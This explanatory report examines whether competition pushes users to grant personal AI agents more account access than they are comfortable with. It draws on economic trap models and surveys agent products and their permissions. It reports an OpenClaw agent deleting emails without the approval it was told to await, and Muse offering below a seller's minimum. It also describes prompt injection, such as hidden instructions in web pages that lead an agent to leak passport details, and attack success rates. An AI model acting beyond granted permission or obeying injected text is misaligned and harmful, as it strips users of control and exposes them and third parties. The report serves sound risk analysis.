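# Competitive pressure to give AI agents broad access, and how it moves users past their own risk tolerance

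## What personal agents ask for, and how to tell when a user exceeds their own risk tolerance

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person through that person's accounts, such as email, calendar, shopping and payments. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, the startup Instinct's agent and the open-source program OpenClaw are examples from 2025 and 2026. They run on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, whereas an agent takes a goal from the user and picks the steps.

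An agent can only work with what it can access. In the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list" and says that the choice of keys determines both how helpful and how risky the agent is. Competition could push users to grant more access. Companies that want their agents to do more than a rival's ask for more, and users who don't want to fall behind may grant more than they are comfortable with. Testing whether this happens requires a careful definition of "more than they are comfortable with".

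### One errand at four levels of access

Suppose a user wants to attend a wedding abroad and asks an agent to arrange the trip.

At the lowest level of access, the agent reads data. It finds the invitation in the user's email, checks the calendar for conflicts and looks up which hotels the user chose before. This saves the user some searching but puts their privacy at risk. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent with data from several parts of a person's life can also infer things the person never disclosed, such as illness, financial distress or immigration status.

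With permission to draft for approval, the agent also drafts an itinerary, fills in the booking form and writes a message to the hotel, and the user checks each item before it goes out. This removes most of the tedious work and adds only modest risk, as long as the user actually checks. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on a software developer's website, describes someone who keeps an email agent at roughly this level. The agent has read-only access to the mailbox and no internet connection, and it writes drafts to a plain text file. The essay acknowledges that such an agent is far less capable. It would be nearly useless for the wedding trip because it couldn't look up fares.

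The next level is acting in an account. The agent sends the messages itself, reserves a room that the user can still cancel, and moves a meeting that clashes with the flight. It can continue the errand while the user sleeps. But its errors now reach other people under the user's name, and some errors, such as deleting a file or sending an indiscreet email to an employer, are hard to undo.

Finally, the agent is allowed to spend or move money. It can complete the task and book a cheap fare that would be gone by morning, but it can also buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong weekend or pay a fraudster. The user can now lose as much as the card or account allows.

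One level of access can lead to another. Many services send password-reset links by email, so someone who takes control of an agent that can act in a mailbox may get into accounts the user never connected. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) stress in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that the danger often comes from a combination of permissions. The programmer Simon Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An ordinary email account provides all three.

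How often an agent asks for approval is separate from what it can access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking every time, through reading freely and taking low-risk actions freely, to performing all supported actions without further prompts. OpenAI labels this last setting an elevated risk. It is automatic approval, which means the agent acts without a person confirming each action. Two users who have connected the same accounts can therefore run quite different risks. Switching back to a stricter setting leaves the accounts connected, and disconnecting them takes a separate step.

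Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out a computer security rule for this problem, the principle of least privilege: a program should get only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For the wedding trip, that might mean access to one month of the calendar, the invitation but not the rest of the inbox, and a card that has a spending cap and expires after the booking.

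The rule fits agents badly because nobody knows at the outset everything the trip will require (perhaps a visa letter, perhaps a message to another guest). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents are valuable because they can adapt to such needs, and that developers are therefore tempted to hand over broad credentials at the start. Agents don't reliably restrict themselves either. In a test with 544 scenarios cited by Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of the 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

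Sometimes users can't give an agent narrow access. In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, the software engineer Alpert (2025) complained that a desktop computer gives its owner no good way to allow access to everything except the bank and the password manager. If the only choices are everything or nothing, picking everything is weak evidence of how much risk a user wanted.

### What can go wrong

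The risk most particular to agents is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a web page, email or file for an instruction and follows it. This works because the language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one body of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A page of hotel reviews, for example, could contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's passport details to some address. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

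How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of coding agents that Anthropic commissioned. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with an automatic checker running. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about 19% succeeded with full access and about 6% with OpenAI's checker on. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, so the figures do not apply directly to consumer products. In June 2026, OpenAI added a Lockdown Mode to protect against prompt injection. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* (Bonifacic, 2026) described it as meant for the small set of users who might need it.

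Agents also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. Grantham-Philips reports that Muse, while selling a man's belongings online, suggested he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Agents may also act beyond their task. In February 2026, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, a security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without waiting. Similarly, an agent arranging a trip might cancel a medical appointment because it overlapped with the flight.

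A user can withdraw an agent's access to a credit card, but by then the agent may have taken in the whole transaction history. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen. So revoking broad access after a week's trial does not undo the exposure.

The remaining risk falls on other people. An inbox holds messages from friends, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to let an agent read them. A user could stay well within their own risk tolerance and still expose these people, because that tolerance only covers risks to the user.

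### Four links in the claim

The claim that competition moves users past their own risk tolerance consists of four claims in sequence, and each could be true even if the next is false.

1. Companies compete by widening access.
2. Users fear losing out if they do without it.
3. Users grant more than their own limit.
4. The limit that counts as normal then shifts.

The link about companies holds only if they compete on access itself. Evidence for it would come from what they launched, when, and how much access they requested for each product. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* both describe a race, and the latter presents Dots as OpenAI's answer to Muse. But companies can also compete on price, speed or polish, and a firm might even win customers by asking for less access.

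Fear of losing out is easy to confuse with wanting a good product. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the security expert Hed Kovetz called the agents "tempting" and said he would love the help, which is attraction to the product. People who feared losing out would want access more once they learned that others have it, or that others are getting the bargains and the jobs.

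Testing whether users exceed their own limits requires a measure of those limits, which the next part discusses. A shift in what is normal would appear in default settings and in what people say they find acceptable, some time after broad access has spread. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on most paid plans of its coding agent, Claude Code, and in October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. Companies' treatment of their own safety rules offers a parallel. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let an AI company lower its safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The paper covers the dangers of whole models and doesn't directly address consumers' accounts, but norms among users could loosen in a similar way.

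If all four links hold, the result may be a collective trap, where each person gains by joining, given what others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody joined. A simple payoff model can show when that happens.

### Two measures of risk tolerance

A user can take more risk for more benefit without exceeding their risk tolerance. Someone who refuses to give an agent their payment card to save ten minutes a month, but agrees when a better agent would save five hours, may have the same attitude to risk and be responding only to the larger benefit. Risk tolerance therefore has to mean a limit on risk for a particular agent with particular benefits, and there are two ways to find that limit.

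One is the limit without rivals, which is the most access a person would give this agent, with its current usefulness and risk, if no competing company or user were pressing them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes two errands that illustrate this limit. In one, the agent notices that the price of a television the user bought has dropped by $300, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Other people's agents don't affect that saving, so a user who opens their purchase records for it would have done so without rivals too, and the grant is within tolerance. In the other, the agent watches for apartments. Suppose that other applicants' agents reply to listings within seconds and pay the deposit immediately. A user who dislikes giving an agent payment rights may do it anyway to avoid losing the apartment. That grant is beyond tolerance, because the user made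 it in response to the other applicants' agents and not because their own agent had become safer or the apartment more attractive.

Given what the others do, granting the access may well be the best choice available to the second user. A grant beyond tolerance in this sense can be rational, so better information alone might not prevent it.

Nobody can observe the same person with and without rivals at the same time. Researchers can instead tell some people that others use the agent and compare them with people who weren't told, or compare how users behaved before and after a rival product appeared. The effect of competition between vendors is harder to isolate than the effect of competition between users, because the agent itself might be worse without vendor competition, so the comparison has to hold the product fixed and vary only the competitive pressure.

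The other measure compares the access a person grants an agent with a limit they stated beforehand, which specifies the accounts it may reach and at what level. This is simpler, and it applies to individuals. Kovetz has stated such a limit, ruling out email, banking details and health records. Alpert hints at how a person's limits and behavior can differ. She describes being unnerved by people who give coding agents blanket approval, but admits that she usually approves each command when asked.

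Stated limits can become outdated as people learn. A user who says "never my bank account" in January and connects it in June may have changed their mind after watching friends use the agent safely for months, and competition may have played no part. Asking the user again afterwards helps. If they still endorse the limit they crossed, that is much stronger evidence that the access they granted exceeded their risk tolerance. The evidence is stronger still if they also granted more access than comparable people do when no one is pressing them.

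### Three other explanations

Even when users clearly grant more access than they said they would, this does not show that competition was the cause, because there are at least three other possible explanations.

Informed acceptance is the least troubling explanation. Users understand the risk and grant access because they judge the benefit to be worth it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, offers some support. Its participants looked harder at requests that were riskier or unexpected, and were most willing to grant permissions that seemed limited. If this explanation is right, the access users grant should depend on the real benefits and dangers of each task, and users should rarely regret granting it, even after an accident of a kind they had foreseen.

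Ignorance means that users do not know what they have agreed to. Matt Robb, the seller whose minimum price Muse undercut, had chosen "always allow" for his Facebook Marketplace profile. He told Grantham-Philips that he had still expected the agent to check with him before it accepted an offer or gave out his address. He largely disconnected it afterwards. If ignorance is the cause, we would expect users to cut back like this once they learn what the permission covers, whatever their rivals are doing.

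The remaining explanation is fatigue and defaults. Approval fatigue means that people who get many requests tend to approve them without reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are evidently capable of refusing. In one study, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. These figures concern coding, and Anthropic published them to justify replacing the prompts with its automatic checker. Still, the decline within a session is hard to attribute to competition, because the testers had nobody to compete with. Defaults have a similar effect on users who never open the settings page. If this explanation is right, users should grant broader access as the number of prompts grows, and the access they grant should follow whatever the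 company preselected.

The explanations come apart most clearly when one condition changes and the rest stay as they were.

| Explanation | Rivals disappear, agent stays the same | Users learn exactly what the risks are | Fewer prompts and narrower defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Grants shrink | Little change, though users may feel uneasy | Users go looking for the wider setting |
| Informed acceptance | No change | No change | Users restore the access they wanted |
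| Ignorance | No change | Grants shrink | Grants shrink only where the new screen makes the risk clear |
| Fatigue and defaults | No change | Little change | Grants shrink |

Real cases will often combine these causes. For example, a company that fears losing users to a rival that is easier to use may remove prompts or preselect a wider setting. Its users then grant more access out of habit, without thinking about competitors, even though competition led the company to make the change. An experiment on users alone would attribute this to fatigue or defaults. Detecting the role of competition requires checking whether the company widened the default soon after a rival did, and what other reasons it had. Anthropic's stated reasons for its August change were safety and fewer interruptions, and its own test results give some support to both.

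## Economic models of rivalry over access

Economists studied choices made under pressure from rivals, like the apartment hunter's, long before AI agents existed. Their models show when competition among users leaves all of them worse off, and when competition among companies makes products safer or more dangerous.

### Hockey helmets and positional goods

After a blow from a hockey stick injured the brain of Boston Bruins player Teddy Green in 1969, *Newsweek* looked at why professionals still played without helmets. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), begins with the magazine's findings. Some players went without helmets out of vanity, others feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that going without was foolish, but he did it because the others did. "If the league made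 us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said. Don Awrey, who saw the injury, announced afterwards that he would start wearing a helmet, but Schelling reports that he didn't. A Taipei Times column about Schelling (2005) adds that players almost always favor a helmet rule in secret ballots.

Only one of the players' reasons, the fear of a disadvantage, concerns winning. Playing without a helmet helps a player, if it helps at all, only against opponents who wear one. Once everyone stops wearing helmets, all the players are in more danger without gaining an advantage.

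The economist Robert Frank has applied similar reasoning to what people buy. A positional good is one whose value depends on how it compares with what other people have, so each purchase makes everyone else's possessions worth a little less to them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American consumers about such goods. Of those who had bought luxury brands for themselves, 44% said they would prefer a world without any of those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% said they would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year. The questions were hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by answering this way.

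An agent's access becomes positional when users are competing for something only some of them can get, even though people don't connect agents to their email for status. For example, replying to a landlord within ten seconds helps an applicant only if the others take longer.

### A worked example of the trap

Suppose a large group of similar users can each give an agent access to their accounts and a payment card. The following sums are illustrative monthly amounts.

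- The access is worth b = $20 in itself, through errands that have nothing to do with other people.
- Its expected loss is c = $50, from a 1% chance of losing $5,000.
- The stake in competition with other users is r = $60. A user gains this much by having access when nobody else does, and loses this much by lacking it when everybody else has it.

Each user's payoff is then

own access × (b − c) + r × (own access − share of others with access),

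where own access is 1 or 0. If nobody grants access, everyone gets 0. The first user to grant it gets 20 − 50 + 60 = +$30, which gives the others a reason to follow. Once they all have, the competitive term is zero and each is left with 20 − 50 = −$30. Nobody wants to withdraw at that point, because a lone refuser gets −$60.

Granting access changes a user's payoff by b − c + r, whatever the others do, so users grant it if c < b + r. If they all grant it, each ends up with b − c, which is a loss if b < c. This is therefore a trap when b < c < b + r, and the example meets that condition because 20 < 50 < 80.

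Without competing users, the r term would be zero and a user would grant access only if b exceeded c. So every grant inside the trap gives an agent more access than the user would allow without rivals.

| Case | Nobody grants | Lone granter | All grant | Lone refuser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | +30 | −30 | −60 | All grant and each loses $30 |
| Smaller stake, r = $20 | 0 | −10 | −30 | −20 | Nobody grants |
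| Safer agent, c = $15 | 0 | +65 | +5 | −60 | All grant and each gains $5 |
| r = $60, but only as a penalty for lacking access | 0 | −30 | −30 | −60 | Either nobody grants or all do |

Lowering r to $20 removes the trap because the advantage no longer makes up for the risk. Lowering c to $15 also removes it, but everyone still grants access, and rightly so. A vendor could lower c to $15 by reducing the monthly chance of a loss from 1% to 0.3%, or by capping the loss at $1,500.

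Schelling also asked how many people would have to refuse together for refusing to benefit them. In the original example, a refuser loses $60 times the share of others who grant access. That is less than the $30 everyone loses under universal access as long as more than half the users refuse. But each refuser would still be $30 better off granting access, so the group needs some way to hold its members to refusing.

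The last row of the table changes one assumption. Access no longer brings an advantage over others and only protects users from falling behind, as it might if landlords came to ignore anyone who took more than a minute to answer. The first user to grant access loses $30. Once more than half of the users have granted it, though, refusing costs more than granting, and the rest grant it too. Schelling treats this as a different kind of problem because a better outcome, once reached, would sustain itself. A widely shared habit of refusing would last without enforcement, whereas in the original example it would not.

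It also means some users have to grant access first. Real users differ, and some value an agent's help at far more than $20. Suppose half the users value it at $100 and grant access well within their tolerance. Under the penalty version, refusing is then no better than granting for the other half, and a few more adopters will make granting the better choice for them.

### What students would pay to quit together

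In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) used real money to measure a trap of this kind. They ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students on TikTok and Instagram, with map apps as a comparison.

The researchers first asked student users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They would later draw an offer at random and make it only to students whose answers implied they would accept, so a student who exaggerated could miss an offer worth taking. Students asked for $55 on average to give up TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The amounts fell to $39 and $37 when they heard that all other participants at their university would also receive offers to quit.

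The decisive question was about a deactivation that would cover every participating student, including the respondent. The average user was willing to pay $24 for such a deactivation of TikTok and $6 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

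The worked example produces the same reversal. When everyone has access, a user would demand $30 to give it up alone and would pay $30 for everyone to give it up. The two amounts add up to r, the loss from being the only one left out. In the experiment, the same sum is about $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram over four weeks.

The students had some reason to doubt that the joint deactivation would happen, since the researchers had promised it only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students. In the 2023 paper, participants put the chance of a joint Instagram deactivation at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platforms' existence even less, so the doubt probably made the trap look smaller than it was. A general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result, because only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps.

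How much of this applies to agents depends on the task. People who leave a social network lose access to other users' posts and messages. An agent that files a refund is much closer to a map app, which is useful no matter who else has one. An agent that hunts for apartments resembles TikTok in that other people's use leaves non-users worse off. Unlike students, who know from daily experience what TikTok does to their evenings, someone who connects a bank account to an agent may never have seen the kind of loss they are risking. Bursztyn and colleagues also caution that college students may not resemble older users.

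Researchers could reuse the design almost unchanged by asking apartment hunters in one city how much money they would want to disconnect only their own agents, and how much they would pay to have all applicants disconnect. If people demanded money in both cases, there would be no trap.

Bursztyn and colleagues also point out that a company in such a market can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. TikTok, for example, hides comments from visitors without an account. An agent vendor could add to the pressure in a similar way by arranging with sellers to release tickets to agents first, which would increase r without improving the agent.

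### Recent models of AI adoption

Several theorists have modeled similar traps in AI use. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models workers who hand their reasoning over to AI and lose the ability to do it themselves. As in the penalty version of the example, workers incur a penalty if their output falls below the average, and each worker's use of AI raises that average for everyone else. In equilibrium nobody incurs the penalty, because the threat of it makes everyone adopt AI.

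In Meng's model, people also come to underestimate the danger because they judge the chance of a crisis by how often one has occurred. Their estimate falls with every quiet period while the real danger grows. Suppose that users in the worked example lower their estimate by a tenth after each month without a loss. The expected loss they perceive falls from $50 to below $20 in nine months, although the true figure is still $50. With a 1% monthly risk, about 91% of users would get through those nine months unharmed. They would then see b as larger than c and be content with access that competition first pushed them to give. Asking users afterwards whether they endorse the limit they crossed could therefore fail to identify people whom competition pushed past it.

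Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers people who delegate work to AI and stop checking the results. Each person's choice is sensible, but together these choices wear down the standards of knowledge that everyone relies on. Hila borrows Schelling's idea that people have different thresholds for joining in. At a party, one person dances alone, another joins when a few are dancing, and the rest wait for a crowd. A few enthusiasts can therefore set off a change that most people would not have started. Hila expects communication and institutional norms to help by committing people to something better than each would choose alone.

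Other models deal with outright contests. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), financial institutions adopt AI to find trading opportunities, which shrink as more institutions find the same ones. Investment keeps growing even though the net advantage is zero, since any institution that stops upgrading falls behind. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) treats academic admissions as a tournament in which applicants use AI to strengthen their applications. Because the number of places is fixed, the applicants compete away the gains.

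These four models concern AI use in general, and none was designed to explain access to personal accounts. They also assume that competitive pressure exists and derive its effects. They imply that a trap would follow if r were large, but finding out how large r is requires observation.

### A race between companies

Companies may also push one another into taking risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this, in which teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

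A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning but makes any victory more dangerous. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n),

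where n is the number of teams, or at full safety if the formula gives 1 or more.

When μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A higher μ also reduces the danger, because the race then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. Information increases the danger. If the two teams in the first case learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds.

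However, extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a chance of disaster of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take fewer safety precautions in this case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

For personal agents, the most useful part of the model is μ. When μ is high, a company can make its agent noticeably better through engineering alone, so it has little need to ask for risky access. But if the quickest way to outdo a rival is to connect the agent to one more account, μ is low and caution puts the company at a disadvantage.

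The rest of the model fits the agent market less well. It has a single winner and a single disaster, while several agent companies can prosper side by side and fix their mistakes after launch. Those differences make the model overstate the danger in this market. But it also assumes that the winning team suffers from the disaster it causes. Depending on the law, an agent company may leave much of the loss to its users, which gives it less reason for caution than a team in the model.

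### Features that buyers can see and security that they can't

Competition can reward risky access even without a race. For example, two agents might have the same price, but one asks for broad access. Each month, it does $20 more of useful work but adds $50 to the user's expected loss. Buyers notice the extra work on the first day. If the chance of a loss is 1% a month, 99 out of 100 people who try the agent for a month will see nothing go wrong. If buyers can't judge the risk any other way, they choose the agent with broad access, and the more cautious company has to lower its price or ask for the same access.

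Each buyer ends up $30 worse off, the same loss as in the trap, although users aren't competing with each other. Ignorance is the immediate reason buyers grant access, and competition between vendors makes that ignorance profitable. A warning that buyers understood would solve this problem, but it wouldn't solve the apartment hunters' problem.

Economists call a market with hidden quality a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad will pay only for average quality. Sellers of good products, which cost more to make, then leave because they can't cover their costs, and average quality falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related weakness in AI markets. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace, and the harm from a leaked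 inbox can be all of these.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave in such a market. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could delegate any of them to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants who saw no labels delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Even when nine of the ten systems were bad, the participants who saw no labels and those who saw only an accuracy score together delegated about a third of their decisions.

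They learned little over the 30 rounds, although they found out after every decision whether it had been correct. Users of a personal agent get much poorer feedback about security, since they may never discover that their data was stolen. The accuracy scores did help people avoid bad systems, even though some bad systems also scored well. The scores clearly raised earnings when three or six of the ten systems were bad, but not reliably when nine were. An imperfect security label might similarly help buyers choose between agents, unless nearly all the agents on the market are already bad.

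### Why most errands may not be contests

The strength of the trap depends on r, which may be close to zero for most tasks people give an agent. Sorting receipts, renewing a prescription or moving a dentist's appointment takes nothing from anybody else. The obvious exceptions are scarce apartments, concert tickets, restaurant tables and jobs, which most people pursue only occasionally. Someone who spends two months out of every four years looking for an apartment, with r = $60 a month during the search, has an average r of $2.50 a month, which is too low to create a trap in the example.

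This reply works only if people withdraw the access afterwards. During the two-month search, granting access brings the user a total of $60 if few others have done the same. If the user then leaves the accounts connected for another 22 months, the expected losses exceed the convenience by $660. A short contest could therefore do lasting harm, though most of it would come from users forgetting to disconnect their accounts.

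Early adopters make the more basic objection that b is much larger than $20. They compare a well-connected agent to a personal assistant, which only the rich could afford until now. If an agent saves five hours a month and the user values an hour at $20, b is $100. That is twice the expected loss, so the user would grant access even with no rivals. The trap requires b < c, so no value of r can create one for these users.

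Other people's agents may even help those who refuse to use one. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, people without an AI delegate gained slightly more on average in games where others used one than the users did (0.218 against 0.201). *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews work on groups that must cooperate to avoid a shared loss. Handing decisions to an agent in advance seems to help these groups, because it commits people to a plan and keeps them from reacting emotionally to what others do. For tasks like these, r could be negative, and the worry would be that too few people use agents.

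These objections considerably narrow the range of cases where the trap applies, but it still holds for contests over scarce things. They also imply that it affects users unevenly. For example, a user who values the help at $20 and is looking for a home in a city full of enthusiasts faces real pressure, even if the enthusiasts are all better off.

### When competition makes agents safer

Competition among vendors can also work in users' favor. If buyers can see how often an agent leaks data or makes a bad purchase, companies will compete on security. A company could advertise that its agent books the same trip with access to only one month of the calendar. In a 2024 brief for the Roosevelt Institute, *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services*, Todd Phillips warned of the opposite danger, a market with too few providers. Those providers would have little incentive to improve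 their agents, and customers with a bad agent might have no alternative.

Sellers may also compete on safety when buyers can't see it, if they pay for accidents themselves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents through fines or damage to their reputation. A firm that spends money to make accidents rarer lowers its costs per sale, which lets it take business from its rivals. The firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (a substitutability of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a firm gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry does.

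The result has limits that matter for agents. Stronger competition can lower total investment in safety, since each firm sells less and has less to gain from a safer product. The supplier of the underlying model may also invest too little, because the firms don't fully pay it for the benefit they get from its safety work. Resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on that model, so an agent startup that rents its model could be careful and still sell a vulnerable product. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main measure of welfare doesn't directly count harm to consumers.

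Making vendors pay for losses would not by itself end competition among users. If the vendor in the worked example refunded every loss and added $50 a month to its price, a user would still gain $80 from access when competing with others, so everyone would buy it and still be $30 worse off. But the vendor would then have a strong reason to make accidents rarer, because a rival with a safer agent could charge less. If competition among vendors cut the cost of accidents from $50 to $15, universal access would leave every user $5 better off.

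## What companies launched, and how much access they asked for

In the race model, caution puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when connecting one more account is the quickest way to outdo a rival. The agents released from July 2025 onward give some idea of whether companies were in that position. The useful details are what each agent could access, what it needed permission to do, and whether the company loosened those terms after a competitor acted.

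| First release | Agent | Price at first | What it could reach | Limits at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | $20 to $200 a month | A browser in the cloud, and connected apps such as Gmail | Asked before purchases, refused bank transfers |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | $100 or $200 a month, 1,000 testers | The user's own browser and logins | Blocked financial sites, asked before purchases |
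| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | Free browser, agent from $20 a month | The user's own browser and logins | Couldn't install extensions, paused on financial sites |
| November 2025 | Gemini Agent (Google) | $250 a month | Google apps such as Gmail, and the web | Asked before purchases and messages |
| November 2025 | Copilot Actions on Windows (Microsoft) | Free to testers | Common folders such as Documents | Off by default |
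| November 2025 | OpenClaw | Free, plus the cost of a model | Nearly everything on the owner's computer | Few |
| January 2026 | Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | From $100 a month | Folders the user chose, and connected apps | Asked before significant actions |
| Summer 2026 | Instinct | Invited testers only | Email, messages, calendar, location, screen | Depended on what the user connected |
| September 8, 2026 | Muse (Meta) | Free, or $20 and $100 for heavier use | Connected apps, a browser, payments | Asked before sensitive actions |
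| September 29, 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | From $100 a month | Connected apps, and a computer in the cloud | Asked before sensitive actions |

Even after Apple revamped its assistant Siri, its AI wasn't really at the agent stage, as Fried (2026) observed in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*.

### Altman's advice and the first agents

ChatGPT agent grew out of Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. Operator handed control back to the user when it got stuck, and it stopped to ask for usernames and passwords. Futurism quoted a user who called it "simply too slow" but was also annoyed that it sometimes failed to ask for help.

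On the day ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he would describe it to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental" and wouldn't yet use it for high-stakes tasks or with a lot of personal information. He recommended giving it the minimum access a task requires, a practice known as the principle of least privilege. For example, an agent looking for a date for a group dinner needs the calendar, but an agent buying clothes needs no access. He considered it riskier to have the agent deal with all the overnight emails without asking any questions, because a malicious email could trick it into leaking data.

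OpenAI built part of this advice into the product. According to the company's launch announcement, the agent asked for permission before taking consequential actions such as purchases, and users had to watch while it sent an email. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, since an injected instruction might have made the agent reveal what ChatGPT remembered about the user.

Anthropic was similarly careful with its browser extension. It reported that its own attacks on the extension succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them, and said it wanted to fix more weaknesses before a general release. OpenAI moved faster with Atlas, a browser it has since retired, and offered it to all Mac users in October 2025. A day later, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection remained "a frontier, unsolved security problem." Users could reduce the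 danger by running the agent while logged out of their accounts. Less than three weeks before Atlas launched, the startup Perplexity had made its own AI browser, Comet, free. In July it had charged $200 a month for it.

### The rise of OpenClaw

OpenClaw came with far fewer limits. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as free software in November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. People run it on their own computers and message it through apps such as WhatsApp. By default, it can read and change files, run programs and use the browser with its owner's permissions. Its documentation warns that no setup is "perfectly secure."

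By the end of January 2026, more than 100,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing website GitHub. A star is only a bookmark, and the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) noted in September that such agents were popular with developers but had not yet caught on widely. Still, Steinberger told the podcaster Lex Fridman in February that both Meta and OpenAI were trying to recruit him. He joined OpenAI that month, and Altman announced that Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents.

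This is some of the best evidence that vendors wanted what OpenClaw had. They could have wanted Steinberger for his engineering rather than for the access his program had, but the two are hard to separate because OpenClaw's appeal was that it could do almost anything on its owner's computer.

### Instinct's data terms and its valuation

The startup Spear Street Technology was testing Instinct with a limited group of users in August 2026. Dotson (2026), in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, describes Instinct as an agent with its own virtual phone and computer. It can call a restaurant or a doctor's office, and exchange files with friends' Instinct agents to organize a trip. If the user shares their location, it also offers suggestions when they arrive somewhere.

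According to Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), linking a Google Workspace account gives Instinct access to the user's calendar, Gmail, Drive, documents, spreadsheets, slides and tasks. Users can also give Instinct their usernames and passwords for other services so that it can sign in as them. The company records how they use its own service, including their keystrokes and cursor positions.

Testers praised the agent but objected to its terms of service. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article, reports that the terms gave the company a broad, perpetual license to train AI models on users' material. Some testers also complained that it had kept and summarized emails after they revoked its access.

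Under its privacy policy, revised on August 26, Instinct trains on users' data unless they opt out. Opting out applies only to future training, so Instinct can keep using models already trained on a user's data. It also doesn't cover material that the company flags for safety review. Instinct warns that the service may be less able to handle a user's needs if they opt out, which gives users a reason not to. Instinct doesn't train at all on data it receives directly from Google Workspace, in keeping with Google's rules for outside apps. The revision came in the same month as the complaints, but they may not have prompted it.

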